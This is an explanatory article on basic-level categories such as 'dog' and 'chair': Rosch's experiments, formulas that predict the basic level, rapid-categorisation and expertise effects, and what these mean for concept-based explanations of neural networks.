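# Basic-level categories and the granularity of concepts in neural networks

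## Levels of categories and the evidence for a basic level

A basic-level category is a category of middling generality, such as "dog", "chair" or "car", which people use more readily than broader or narrower categories. Every object belongs to many categories at once. A poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal, so all three names are correct for a poodle. Psychologists call a set of categories nested like this a taxonomy, and they distinguish its superordinate level (animal), basic level (dog) and subordinate level (poodle). A category's granularity is how general or specific it is.

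The idea comes from the study of people, but it also raises the question of whether neural networks, the computer systems behind image recognition and chatbots, favour the same level as people when they sort pictures. Anyone who wants to explain what a network has picked up from a picture also has to decide whether the right word is "animal", "dog" or "poodle".

### Brown's question

In *How Shall a Thing Be Called?*, the psychologist Roger Brown (1958) considered a coin in his pocket that could be called a dime, money, a metal object, a thing or a 1952 dime. Adults naming such a coin for a child vary little in their choice: they say "dime" or "money" and hardly ever "metal object". Brown asked what determines this choice. Parents like to give small children short words, which also tend to be common, but brevity and frequency don't fully explain the choice, because adults call a pineapple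 a "pineapple" even though "fruit" is shorter and more common. "Pineapple" is surely the more common word when people are naming pineapples, but that doesn't explain why they prefer it.

Brown argued that the ordinary name for a thing groups it with others that people treat alike, at what he called the "level of usual utility". One dime buys as much as another but a different amount from a nickel, so "dime" is a useful word, while a proper name for each dime would be a nuisance. The useful level varies between people. A family calls its dog Prince, while strangers call him a dog. A toddler only needs to learn not to swallow coins, so "money" is specific enough. Vocabulary therefore has no fixed direction of growth. A child may learn "fish" first and later add both the more specific "perch" and the more general "vertebrate".

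He also warned against inferring a child's concepts from the child's vocabulary, because adults determine the order in which children learn words. A child who calls every four-legged creature a dog has formed a broad category, but the parents don't teach the word "quadruped" and instead correct the child until "dog" covers only dogs.

### Four experiments that define the basic level

Brown had offered observations and an argument, and Eleanor Rosch's group at Berkeley added experiments. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that categories follow a structure already present in the world as people perceive it. Attributes tend to occur together, so a creature with feathers very probably has wings, and a creature with fur probably does not. Narrow categories let a person predict more about each member, while broad ones save the effort of telling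 apart things whose differences do not matter. On this account, the basic level is the most general level at which the members of a category still have a great deal in common. Rosch and colleagues also formalized the idea as cue validity, which adds up how strongly each attribute indicates the category.

They used nine taxonomies of everyday things: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds. Each had one superordinate name, three at the level they expected to be basic, and two subordinate names under each of those three, for ninety names in all. For instance, "furniture" included "chair", "table" and "lamp", and "chair" included "kitchen chair" and "living room chair".

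In the first experiment, 200 students had ninety seconds per name to list every attribute they could think of. Each student saw names from only one level, twenty students worked on each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of the twenty wrote it. Seven judges then corrected the lists, adding or removing an attribute only when all seven agreed. Excluding trees, fish and birds, the corrected lists averaged 1.7 attributes at the superordinate level, 8.7 at the basic level and 10.3 at the subordinate level. "Furniture" had none. "Chair" had legs, a seat, a back, arms and five more, and "kitchen chair" added nothing to "chair". Vehicles fit this pattern least well. Names such as "sports car" had about five more attributes than names such as "car", but the increase from "vehicle" to names such as "car" was still twice as large. Because lists made from memory might reflect the way people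 store words, two more participants listed attributes while looking at twenty actual examples of each of several objects. Their lists matched the earlier ones almost perfectly.

In the second experiment, students had three minutes per name to describe the muscle movements they make when they use the object. A movement counted as shared when at least four of the twenty students listed the same movement of the same body part at the same point in the sequence. For the same six taxonomies, the average number of shared movements was 1.7 for superordinate names such as "furniture", 17.7 for basic-level names such as "chair", and 17.4 for subordinate names such as "kitchen chair". People agree closely on how to sit down on a chair, and they sit down on a kitchen chair the same way, but no one way of moving applies to furniture in general.

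Both results depend on words, so Rosch and colleagues also compared the outlines of objects. They picked pictures at random from pools of at least a hundred per category, traced them, and adjusted the tracings to the same size and orientation. They then laid one tracing over another and computed the ratio of the area the two shapes shared to the area they did not. For 15 of 16 categories, an outline overlapped more with others of its own kind (a car on a car) than with outlines from elsewhere in the same superordinate category (a car on a motorcycle). Outlines from a narrower category, such as two sports cars, usually overlapped somewhat more, but in every case this increase was much smaller than the one from the superordinate category to the car level.

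The fourth experiment tested whether forty students could identify "average" shapes, made by drawing a line midway between two outlines. When both outlines came from one basic-level category, students picked the right superordinate category out of eight for 27 of 32 drawings, and named the object itself for 25. When the outlines came from two different basic-level categories, such as a chair and a bed, students picked the right superordinate category for only 11 of 32. They did better than guessing only on those mixed drawings in which one of the two objects was still recognisable.

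An object's parts may explain why attributes, movements and shapes all change at the same level. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, took the 1976 attribute lists and separated parts (a handle, a blade, a seat) from all other attributes. Parts made up 20% of the attributes at the superordinate level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the subordinate level. A part has both an appearance and a use, as a handle is long and thin and is also what people grasp. The arrangement of parts may fix both an object's outline and the way people handle it.

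In these four experiments, results improve greatly from the superordinate to the basic level but change little below it, where subordinate categories do about as well as basic ones or slightly better. Only some of the later experiments show a true basic-level advantage, with worse performance at both the superordinate and subordinate levels.

### Recognising, naming and learning

Rosch and colleagues ran eight further experiments on perception, development and language, four of which compared all three levels directly. The figures leave out trees, fish and birds.

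| Measure | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side chosen for a half-hidden picture, after hearing its name | 69% | 90% | 88% |
| Time to judge two photographs identical, after hearing the name | 620 ms | 554 ms | 568 ms |
| Time to confirm that a picture fits a name | 591 ms | 535 ms | 659 ms |
| Categories with a settled sign in American Sign Language | 33% | 90% | 8% |

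In the first of these tasks, students saw a card for a fifth of a second through a patchy mask and had to say which side held the object. They were right 81% of the time with no name beforehand, and hearing "chair" first improved their accuracy, but hearing "furniture" did not. The second task used priming, in which a cue prepares a person for what follows. Students decided whether two photographs were physically identical. A basic or subordinate name sped them up by more than 40 milliseconds compared with no name, but a superordinate name did not help. Rosch and colleagues took both results to mean that "chair" is about the most general word that can call up a usable mental picture, although neither result distinguishes the effect of "chair" from that of "kitchen chair".

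In the verification task, students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. They were fastest with the basic name, slower with the superordinate and slowest with the subordinate. One weakness is that the false names always came from a different superordinate category, so a picture of a chair might follow the word "apple" but never the word "table". Van Hoef, Connell and Lynott (2023) repeated the test in *The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage*, with 30 participants, 72 pictures and a plan published in advance. They included harder false pairs, such as the word "cow" with a picture of a buffalo. Participants were again fastest with basic names, but superordinate names were now the slowest: answers took 37 milliseconds longer with subordinate names than with basic names, and 84 milliseconds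 longer with superordinate ones. The order of the other two levels seems to be less stable than the basic-level advantage, which can also shift with expertise and with very brief exposures.

Researchers still dispute what causes the basic-level advantage. On one view, people enter a stored hierarchy at the basic level, and moving up or down from there takes time. On another, people store no hierarchy and are quickest at "dog" because dogs resemble one another and differ from birds. Van Hoef and colleagues proposed a third view, that speed depends on how far the named category and the pictured thing overlap in sensory and bodily experience, and in the contexts where their names occur. Their data favoured sensory and bodily overlap over the three discrete levels as a predictor of speed, by a factor of about 5, but favoured the three levels as a predictor of accuracy, by a factor of about 165.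 These mixed results leave open the possibility that people are quickest at "dog" without storing levels.

In the paper's most one-sided result, students wrote names under pictures of 54 objects, and 1,595 of their 1,618 names were basic-level. Some students had packets that included both kinds of chair, both kinds of table and so on, but they still wrote "chair" even though only a subordinate name would tell the pictures apart. Students from the same pool made no errors on the superordinate names and few on the subordinate ones, so not knowing the other names does not explain the result. Word frequency does not explain it either, since the superordinate word was more common in print than the basic-level one in nine of the fifteen available comparisons.

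Children show the same preference. In early recordings of Sarah, a child whose speech Brown had studied, Rosch and colleagues found that nearly every noun she used from the nine taxonomies was a basic-level one. Brown's warning applies here, because her word choice could simply reflect what adults said to her. The sorting experiments are better evidence because they do not require children to name anything. Given three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing, three-year-olds were right 99% of the time when the pair shared a basic-level category, such as two cats. When the pair shared only a superordinate category, such as a cat and a dog shown with a car, they were right 55% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The same children could correctly name only 65% of the basic-level pairs. Four-year-olds had nearly closed the gap on this easy task, but when five- and six-year-olds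 had to sort sixteen pictures into four groups, almost all succeeded with basic-level groups and only half with superordinate ones.

### Why "tree" came out basic and "oak" did not

Anthropologists, especially Brent Berlin, had found that the plant and animal names of traditional societies centre on roughly the level of the biological genus, such as oak, maple or trout. Rosch and colleagues therefore expected "oak" to be basic and "tree" to be superordinate, but for the students they tested, the basic level was one step higher, at "tree". Similarly, "bird" had 14 attributes on the corrected lists, against an average of 16 for "cardinal", "eagle" and "sparrow". The movements and the signs in American Sign Language followed the same pattern.

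The anthropologists may have been wrong, because the genus may not be a clean bundle of attributes. Across North America, oaks and maples overlap in the shape of the tree, the leaf and the seed. Berlin replied that villagers meet only the few species that grow near them, and that the genera are distinct among those species. Rosch and colleagues largely agreed with him. They concluded that biological taxonomies probably contain two possible basic levels and that city-dwelling students knew too little to use the lower one. Rosch later gave the same explanation without hesitation in *Principles of Categorization*. It has slight support from the fact that "dog" and "cat" sit a step lower in the animal taxonomy than "bird" and "fish", and that Americans know mammals better than other animals.

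The 1976 attribute lists had no entries for "plant" or "animal", so they could not show a jump in attributes at "tree" and "bird". Tversky and Hemenway collected the missing lists. Parts made up 25% of the attributes that students gave for "plant" and "animal", 70% for "tree", "flower", "fish" and "bird", and 46% for their subtypes. With all attributes counted, the jump was too weak to establish a basic level for living things, so the evidence that "bird" is a basic-level category is weaker than the evidence for "chair".

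Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation either. Medin and Waxman, in *Conceptual organization*, add two other possibilities: that cities and temperate climates offer fewer kinds of plant and animal to tell apart, and that anthropologists and psychologists were measuring different things. They report experiments in which American undergraduates learned that downy woodpeckers have some enzyme and then judged how likely it was that all woodpeckers, all birds or all animals have it. Their confidence dropped after "all woodpeckers", whereas it should have stayed high up to "all birds" if "bird" were the privileged level. Itzaj Maya adults in Guatemala, who know the forest around them very well, gave virtually the same pattern. So people with little knowledge of nature, much like Rosch's students, reason at the level of the woodpecker, even though such students name and describe at the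 level of the bird. The most useful level for naming appears to differ from the most useful level for inference, although the samples were different and nobody had yet given one group every test.

### Networks, labels and explanation by concepts

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure sets these values by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and changing the values to reduce the error. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

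A network that classifies pictures is usually trained to output the label that somebody has attached to each picture. The same photograph can be labelled "animal", "dog" or "poodle", and whoever builds the data set chooses which. That choice sets the level of category the network is taught, as parents' naming does for children in Brown's account.

Between the pixels and the answer, the network computes long lists of numbers, which are its internal representation of the picture. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input x into the internal representation and g turns that representation into a prediction. The labels directly constrain only the prediction, so training can produce any h from which g can predict the labels well.

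Concept-based explanations account for a network's predictions through properties of the input that a person can understand. In an example from Kůr and colleagues, the presence of wheels may help explain why a network classifies an image as a vehicle. They define a concept as any function that gives each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Some methods build a network that first scores the concepts and then predicts from those scores. This usually requires concept annotations ("has wheels: yes") as well as class labels. Other methods look for concepts inside a trained network without changing it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains that many of these methods assume each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of internal representations, which lets them measure how strongly a concept is present in the representation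 of a given image.

That definition doesn't fix the granularity, since "animal", "dog" and "poodle" are all functions from pictures to numbers between 0 and 1. Kůr and colleagues discuss one constraint, completeness, which is whether the concept scores retain enough information to recover the network's outputs. A score for "animal" alone is not enough if the network separates poodles from beagles. Scoring every breed satisfies the constraint but only repeats the outputs that needed explaining.

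The basic level is the obvious candidate for an intermediate level, but the term combines several criteria. It is the level whose names people use most, whose categories adults recognise fastest and children learn earliest, and whose categories are most informative for the number of distinctions they require. Rosch cautioned that her principles concern the categories found in a culture, and are not a theory of how children acquire categories or a model of how adults process them.

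In a network, each criterion needs its own measurement. Researchers can get the preferred name from the output of a model that writes text, track the order of learning by testing a network at intervals during training, and calculate informativeness from the data or the internal representation. Speed has no close counterpart, because an ordinary image classifier runs through the same layers for every picture. There is also less reason to expect the criteria to agree than in people. The people in the 1976 experiments had similar bodies, had all sat on chairs, and had lived among speakers who said "chair". A network trained on photographs with breed labels has no such experience. It outputs "poodle" because it has no output for "dog", even if its internal representation places all the dogs close together.

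## Formulas that predict which level is basic

If the basic level comes from how attributes cluster in the world, it should be possible to calculate it from a table of objects and their attributes. Such a formula would help explain why "dog" is privileged, and researchers could apply it to a network's training data as easily as to the attribute lists that Rosch's students wrote. It would have to balance what Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, calls informativeness, which favours narrow categories, against distinctiveness, which favours broad ones. For example, "two-door sedan" is informative because its members share many attributes, but it is not very distinctive because they also closely resemble four-door sedans.

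### Cue validity

Rosch and colleagues claimed that basic categories have the highest cue validity. The cue validity of a single attribute is P(category | attribute), the probability that an object with the attribute belongs to the category. For example, the cue validity of wings for "bird" is the share of winged things that are birds.

Gregory Murphy objected in 1982 that cue validity, P(category | attribute), cannot pick out a middle level. Every bird is an animal, so a winged thing is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Cue validity therefore never falls as a category gets broader, and the broadest category always has the highest value or ties for it. The reverse probability, P(attribute | category), has the opposite fault. Corter and Gluck (1992) point out in *Explaining Basic Categories* that a robin is more likely to fly than a bird is, so this measure generally favours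 the narrowest category.

Rosch could partly avoid this problem because her score for a whole category is a sum over its attributes. She argued that "furniture" scores low because its members share so few. If the sum includes only attributes common to all members, it can peak at an intermediate level. But the peak then depends mostly on that restriction, and someone has to decide how widely members must share an attribute before it counts.

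### Jones's rule and category utility

In 1983 Jones proposed multiplying the two probabilities. The product, P(category | attribute) × P(attribute | category), is called collocation. It is high only when most things with the attribute are in the category and most things in the category have the attribute. The method assigns each attribute to the category where its collocation is highest, and the basic level is the one whose categories receive the most attributes. Corter and Gluck found the idea plausible but saw no reason to multiply the probabilities rather than combine them in some other way, or to count an attribute in favour of only one category.

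They derived their own measure, category utility, from a guessing game. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, had introduced it seven years earlier. A person has to guess whether an unseen object has attribute f. Experiments on such guessing suggest that people match probabilities: if 60% of objects have f, they guess "yes" about 60% of the time. The chance that an object has f and the person says so is therefore P(f) × P(f), or P(f)². If the person learns that the object belongs to category c, the chance becomes P(f|c)². Category utility adds up this gain over all the attributes and multiplies it by how often the category comes up:

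CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

Corter and Gluck illustrate category utility with tabloid newspapers. Suppose a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60% of all newspapers. The picture contributes 0.33 × (0.9² − 0.6²), or about 0.15, to the category's utility. All newspapers, including tabloids, are printed in black ink, so the ink contributes nothing.

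Corter and Gluck show that a version of category utility without the squared probabilities ranks categories almost identically. This version uses information theory to measure how much a category's name reduces uncertainty about the attributes. In machine learning, Fisher's 1987 program COBWEB groups objects into categories so as to maximise average category utility. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes a descendant of COBWEB that maximises mutual information, which is how much knowing either the category or the attributes reduces uncertainty about the other.

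### A worked example

Gosselin and Schyns (1997), in *Debunking the Basic Level*, describe a simple hierarchy on which anyone can check these formulas by hand. It represents a set of fictitious tools from a 1982 experiment by Murphy and Smith. The two superordinate categories are pounders and cutters. Pounders divide into hammers and bricks, and cutters into knives and pizza cutters. Each of these four basic categories has two subordinate kinds, and all eight kinds are equally common. Each superordinate category has 1 attribute of its own, each basic category 3 and each subordinate category 1, for a total of 22. Objects inherit the attributes of the categories above them.

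If all 22 attributes enter the sum, cue validity averages 11 for superordinate categories, 5.5 for basic ones and 2.75 for subordinate ones. For any attribute, the probabilities across all the categories at one level add up to 1, so the average is always the number of attributes divided by the number of categories. If only the attributes common to all members count, as Rosch seems to have intended, the sums are 1, 3.5 and 2.75, and the basic level scores highest.

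Jones's rule also selects "hammer". The three hammer attributes have a collocation of 1 with "hammer", since all hammers have them and nothing else does. Their collocation with "pounder" is 0.5, because half the pounders lack them, and with one kind of hammer it is also 0.5, because half the things with these attributes are the other kind. "Hammer" therefore gets the credit for all three. Every other attribute is credited to the category it defines, so the totals are 1 for "pounder", 3 for "hammer" and 1 for each kind of hammer.

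For category utility, take "hammer" again, which covers a quarter of the tools:

- The pounder attribute adds 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the cutter attribute subtracts 0.25.
- The three hammer attributes add 2.81 between them, and the nine attributes of the other basic categories subtract 0.56.
- The two attributes that separate the kinds of hammer add 0.47, and the other six subordinate attributes subtract 0.09.

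The total is 3.13, and a quarter of that is 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.69 for a superordinate category and 0.45 for a subordinate one.

Both measures therefore select the basic level here, but they react very differently when the attribute counts change.

| Attributes per category (superordinate, basic, subordinate) | Category utility | Winner by category utility | Winner by Jones's rule |
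|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1 | 0.69, 0.78, 0.45 | basic | basic |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.94, 0.91, 0.52 | superordinate | basic |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.27 | superordinate | tie |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.88, 1.06, 0.78 | basic | subordinate |
| 1, 3, 23 | 2.06, 2.84, 2.86 | subordinate | subordinate |

Adding one attribute to pounders and one to cutters is enough to move the highest category utility up a level. To move it down a level, every subordinate category needs 23 attributes of its own, whereas four are enough under Jones's rule. Moving it down takes so many because category utility includes the factor P(c), which halves with each step down this hierarchy. Knowing that something is a particular kind of hammer tells a person more than knowing that it is a hammer, but the person can use that knowledge only half as often.

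The result also depends on averaging category utility over the categories at a level. If it were summed instead, the totals would be 1.38, 3.13 and 3.63, and the narrowest level would score highest. With sums, the narrowest level would score highest or tie in any hierarchy, because finer distinctions never make the guesses worse on average. Averaging in effect penalizes each additional category. Some penalty is reasonable, since Rosch's principle was to get the most information for the least effort, but the guessing game does not determine how large it should be.

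### How the formulas compare with people

Corter and Gluck first tested category utility on the 1976 attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. All nine basic categories scored higher than the categories above and below them. The test was easier than it sounds, because they compared apples only with other fruit. When every item is a fruit, knowing that one of them is a fruit doesn't help anyone guess its attributes, so the superordinate level automatically scored zero. When they added an imaginary contrasting category with none of the same attributes, category utility picked the basic level in only five of nine cases. It still did so for all the furniture and for guitars and pianos, but "fruit" now scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When they assumed that the contrasting category shared two of fruit's attributes, "apple" and "peach" again scored higher than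 "fruit". The predicted basic level therefore depends on which other categories are included in the comparison.

Artificial categories avoid this problem, because the experimenter decides what exists. In Murphy and Smith's experiment, people learned names for fictitious tools at three levels and then judged whether a picture matched a name. They took 678 milliseconds at the middle level, 723 at the narrow level and 879 at the broad one. Corter and Gluck calculated category utilities of 0.47, 0.30 and 0.31 for these levels, in the same order. The measure is highest at the level where people were fastest, but it doesn't predict that the broad level would be so much slower than the narrow one. Corter and Gluck also used an experiment by Hoffmann and Ziessler, who had built three hierarchies of simple drawings in which the basic level was the top, the middle and the bottom respectively. Category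 utility was highest at the basic level in all three, although in the first the middle level tied with the top.

Gosselin and Schyns set a harder test, which was whether a formula could predict the whole order of speeds. They also proposed a competitor, later named SLIP (Strategy Length & Internal Practicability), which models how a person might check a picture against a name. In SLIP, an ideal categorizer makes the fewest tests that settle the question, but its attention occasionally slips and it tests an attribute at random. Its speed depends on how many tests it needs and how easily each one succeeds. Identifying a pink Porsche in a car park that also has a pink Toyota and a lime Porsche takes two tests, one for colour and one for shape. How easily a test succeeds depends partly on how many attributes would serve equally well. If three attributes each identify a hammer, a random test is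 more likely to pick a useful one than if only one attribute did.

When all the tests are equally easy, the average number of attempts is n/ψ, where n is the number of tests needed and ψ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For the toy hierarchy, with attention slipping half the time, the average is about 1.91 attempts at the superordinate level, 1.76 at the basic level and 1.91 at the subordinate level. SLIP therefore also predicts a basic-level advantage, and it has no built-in bias toward broad categories.

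Gosselin and Schyns tested the three measures against eight published experiments, each with three levels, and counted how many of the 24 levels each measure put in the right place. Jones's rule and SLIP each got 20 and category utility got 12, while random ordering would get 8 on average. Category utility did worst where people were quick at the narrowest level. For example, dog and bird experts listed about as many new attributes at the narrow level as at the middle one, and Gosselin and Schyns calculated that category utility could match the experts' speeds only if each narrow category had at least 29 more attributes. Jones's rule and SLIP tied because contrasting categories in these experiments shared no attributes, and in that case both measures depend on the same count of attributes per category.

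To test SLIP against Jones's rule and category utility, Gosselin and Schyns (2000), in *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance*, built new objects out of chains of simple solid shapes, with only two levels of category. In one hierarchy, people could identify a broad category from one shape but had to check two to identify a narrow one. They took 896 milliseconds for the broad categories and 1,256 for the narrow ones. In another hierarchy, the broad categories needed two shapes and the narrow ones needed one, and people took 1,240 milliseconds for the broad categories and 948 for the narrow ones. Jones's rule and category utility both favoured the broad level in both hierarchies. Across seven such conditions, SLIP correctly predicted the results of all seven, Jones's rule five and category utility four.

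These results are good evidence that the number of necessary tests affects speed, but weaker evidence that SLIP describes how people recognise ordinary dogs and chairs. The participants had memorised each category as a list of defining shapes and picked out the right list again before every picture, so the task closely resembled the model's procedure. Gosselin and Schyns also warn that the published experiments available for such comparisons, 22 by the time of this paper, favour one ordering. A formula that always predicted "middle fastest, then broad, then narrow" would be right 58% of the time.

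Category utility can also be defended, because Corter and Gluck proposed it to explain which categories survive in a language by being useful to its speakers, not as a theory of speed. They called it naive to expect any such measure to predict the ease of learning in all situations. But they cited reaction times that agreed with their measure, so it seems fair to count those that disagree.

### Which attributes count

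A longstanding objection to all of these formulas is that their results depend on which attributes are included. In the toy hierarchy, adding one attribute for pounders and one for cutters changed which level had the highest category utility, and a real hammer has no fixed number of attributes. Rosch raised a version of this objection to her own work. She had at first thought that attributes were simply present in the world, but some that her students listed made sense only to someone who already had the categories. Nobody would call part of an object a "seat" without knowing that the object was something like a chair, and a piano is "large" for furniture but small next to a building. If categories help to produce the attributes, then calculating the categories from those attributes is partly circular.

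The level that a formula predicts to be basic also depends on which attributes the analyst chooses. *MeSH Concept Relevance and Knowledge Evolution* (2024) applies category utility to a taxonomy of medical subject headings and uses published articles as the attributes, so a heading "has" an article if the article is tagged with it. This is a sensible way to find headings that are useful for searching, but it has little to do with the symptoms of a disease or how doctors recognise it. Using symptoms as the attributes could easily lead the formula to predict a different level.

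The details of the calculation can change which level a rule selects, even for the same objects. For Murphy and Smith's tools, Gosselin and Schyns found that Jones's rule selects the middle level, while Corter and Gluck found that it selects the broadest. The two pairs described the tools somewhat differently, but they also applied the rule differently. Gosselin and Schyns compared all the categories at once, so an attribute found only on bricks went to "brick". Corter and Gluck compared only categories nested inside one another, such as one kind of hammer, "hammer" and "pounder", so the brick's attribute went to "pounder", because hammers lack it. Applied this way to the toy hierarchy, the rule gives 6 credits to the superordinate category, 4 to the basic and 1 to the subordinate, even if attributes found only on cutters are ignored. Comparing only nested categories probably explains some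 of the poor results that Corter and Gluck report for Jones's rule.

There are several partial replies to the objection. One is to use objects whose attributes the experimenter has designed. Murphy made rectangles of coloured paper that differed in colour, size, border and surface pattern but had almost no parts, and he gave the middle categories most of the distinguishing attributes. A basic level still appeared. He concluded that parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level, which counts against the idea that they have a special role. When people listed the attributes of these figures, they gave on average 1 at the broad level, 5.75 more at the middle level and 0.87 more at the narrow level, whereas the design had 1, 3 and 1. So attribute lists can recover the general pattern of a hierarchy, though not the exact counts. This makes them much less reliable for identifying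 the basic level when the result depends on one or two attributes than when the middle level is far ahead.

Another reply is to take the attributes from pictures instead of people's descriptions. *Searching for Category-Consistent Features* used computer vision on 4,800 images to extract the visual properties that recur across a category's members, for 68 categories across all three levels. This removes the influence of words on the list of attributes, but the choice of vision method now determines what can count as an attribute. Corter and Gluck allow that some attributes are more noticeable than others and suggest weighting them accordingly, but the weights would then need their own justification.

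### Finding basic-level words automatically

Most categories have no attribute table. WordNet, a database of English words widely used in computing, groups synonyms into about 117,000 sets and arranges them by generality, so "fruit" is a hypernym (a broader word) of "apple", and "Granny Smith" is a hyponym (a narrower one). It does not mark "apple" as the ordinary name. In *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2019) wanted to add that information so that, for example, a program describing a photograph could choose a natural word. They could not use category utility because hierarchies like WordNet seldom record attributes such as "can fly".

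Hollink and colleagues trained a classifier to identify basic-level concepts from indirect signs. Basic-level words tend to be short and common and to have several meanings, so the classifier used each word's length, frequency in books and number of meanings, along with its depth in the hierarchy and the length of its definition. Two of the researchers labelled 518 sets of synonyms for hand tools, edible fruit and musical instruments as basic or not basic, and they trained the classifier on the 453 sets on which the two agreed.

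The classifier did well within a single domain. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on basic and on non-basic words, was 95% for fruit and 84% for musical instruments, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on two domains and testing it on the third lowered balanced accuracy to between 62% and 69%. Depth was the most useful feature overall, but the depth that marks the basic level among fruits may not mark it among tools. Dividing structural measures, such as depth and definition length, by their average in each domain raised balanced accuracy to 84% for tools and 82% for fruit, but only to 68% for instruments.

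The classifier agreed with either annotator little more often than chance on the 65 synonym sets they had labelled differently. For example, one annotator marked "berry" as basic, while the other marked "strawberry" and "blackberry". Hollink and colleagues suggest that some concepts may have no clear basic level. Their labels record which concepts two people familiar with the theory considered basic, not how quickly anyone recognised or named the things.

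In *Synthetic Textual Features for the Large-Scale Detection of Basic-level Categories*, Chen and Teufel (2021) returned to Rosch's original idea, cue validity. They point out that nobody had tested it on a large scale, because it needs attributes such as "has tail" for "cat", and that a method which avoids such attributes cannot test Rosch's hypothesis. Their own method, for English and Mandarin, gets substitute attributes from text.

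Researchers who only need a list of basic categories may still ask people. For *ImageNet*, a large collection of photographs labelled with WordNet categories, *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) had online workers classify 1,860 categories as superordinate, basic or subordinate. The researchers settled some of the disagreements by hand, ended up with 308 basic categories, and trained a network on them.

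## When people are quicker with broader or narrower categories

How quickly people name a category at a given level depends on the task and on their expertise. People can be quicker with "animal" than with "dog" when they only glimpse a picture, and a birdwatcher can be as quick with "robin" as with "bird". A fixed list of basic categories, like the one for ImageNet, leaves out this variation, so anyone who tests whether a neural network favours the basic level has to decide which people the network should resemble, and in which task.

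### Spotting the animal before the dog

Rosch's participants were fastest to confirm a picture's basic name, but they had to process a new word on every trial. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009) removed most of the language from the task by telling people in advance whether to look for animals, birds or dogs. They flashed photographs of natural scenes for 26 milliseconds each, and people lifted a finger from a button if the scene contained the target. Nobody saw a photograph twice, but across the group the same bird and dog pictures were targets in both the broad task (animals) and the narrow one (birds or dogs).

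One group of 18 people took 394 milliseconds on average to respond to animals and 434 to respond to birds. Another group of 18 took 386 milliseconds for animals and 452 for dogs. So people took about 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to recognize something as a bird or a dog than as an animal. They also made slightly more mistakes in the narrow tasks, and at least 90% of their false alarms there were responses to other animals. For instance, people looking for dogs responded to 38.5% of the bears, while people looking for birds responded to 6% of them.

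These errors suggest a weakness in the comparison, because half of the non-targets in the dog task were other animals, many of which look somewhat like dogs, while those in the animal task were things like plants, buildings and people. Macé and colleagues therefore ran the dog task again with 14 participants and varied the share of animals among the non-targets.

| Target | Non-targets | Average response time | Accuracy |
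|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | No animals | 395 ms | 94.8% |
| Dog | No animals | 391 ms | 96.4% |
| Dog | Half other animals | 459 ms | 92.3% |
| Dog | All other animals | 478 ms | 90.1% |

When there were no other animals to reject, people found dogs as quickly as they found animals. Macé and colleagues conclude that the visual system first produces a coarse representation, which is enough for "animal", and needs more time to produce one detailed enough for "dog". A more sceptical reading is that people slow down whenever targets and non-targets look alike, whatever the level. Sofer, Crouzet and Serre (2015) provide some support for this reading in *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model*. They trained classifiers on photographs of scenes and measured how far each picture lay from the boundary between two categories. This distance predicted how people's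 responses varied from one task to another, including in an experiment the researchers designed to challenge the usual interpretation of the broad-category advantage.

Similarity probably isn't the whole explanation, though. *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* reports a clear advantage for broad categories in a rapid two-way choice, even with similarity controlled. In *The Time-Course of Ultrarapid Categorization*, Vanmarcke, Calders and Wagemans (2016) showed 136 students pictures for 16 to 80 milliseconds, each followed by a scrambled image to interrupt further processing. The students were consistently more accurate with broad categories such as "vehicle" than with basic ones such as "plane".

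Tests of neural networks have the same problem. If a network separates animals from furniture more accurately than it separates dogs from wolves, the reason may be that wolves look like dogs. To compare levels fairly, researchers need alternatives that are about equally similar to the correct answer at each level, or they should at least report which alternatives the network had to reject.

### Brief exposures and repeated targets

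Palmeri and Mack (2015), in *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, point out that rapid tasks differ from Rosch's in how often the target changes, as well as in exposure time. Rapid tasks show each picture for 30 milliseconds or less, and they usually keep the same target for hundreds of trials. In the standard verification task, the picture stays visible for longer and the target changes from trial to trial, so a person might check for "animal", then "bird", then "indigo bunting". Researchers who compared the two kinds of task had mostly attributed the different results to exposure time.

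Mack and Palmeri varied exposure and targets separately, and the basic-level advantage disappeared only when the exposure was brief and the target stayed the same. When the exposure was equally brief but the target changed level between trials, people were again fastest at the basic level. According to *The Dynamics of Categorization*, a dissertation on the same puzzle, four repetitions of a broad target were enough to eliminate the advantage in an otherwise standard task.

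People recognize a dog as an animal before they recognize it as a dog mainly when they have been looking for animals for a while. It isn't obvious why preparation should help more with "animal" than with "dog", and Palmeri and Mack regard the result as a challenge to existing theories. Vanmarcke and colleagues suggest that people who know the target in advance can prepare to detect the relevant visual properties, and that this favours coarse distinctions.

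### Experts, penguins and famous faces

Rosch and colleagues noticed that one of their participants, an airplane mechanic, answered questions about airplanes quite differently from everyone else. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied this effect of knowledge directly. They recruited twelve dog experts and twelve birdwatchers for each experiment, all with at least ten years of experience. Everyone took the tests for both dogs and birds, so each group served as novices in the other's area of expertise.

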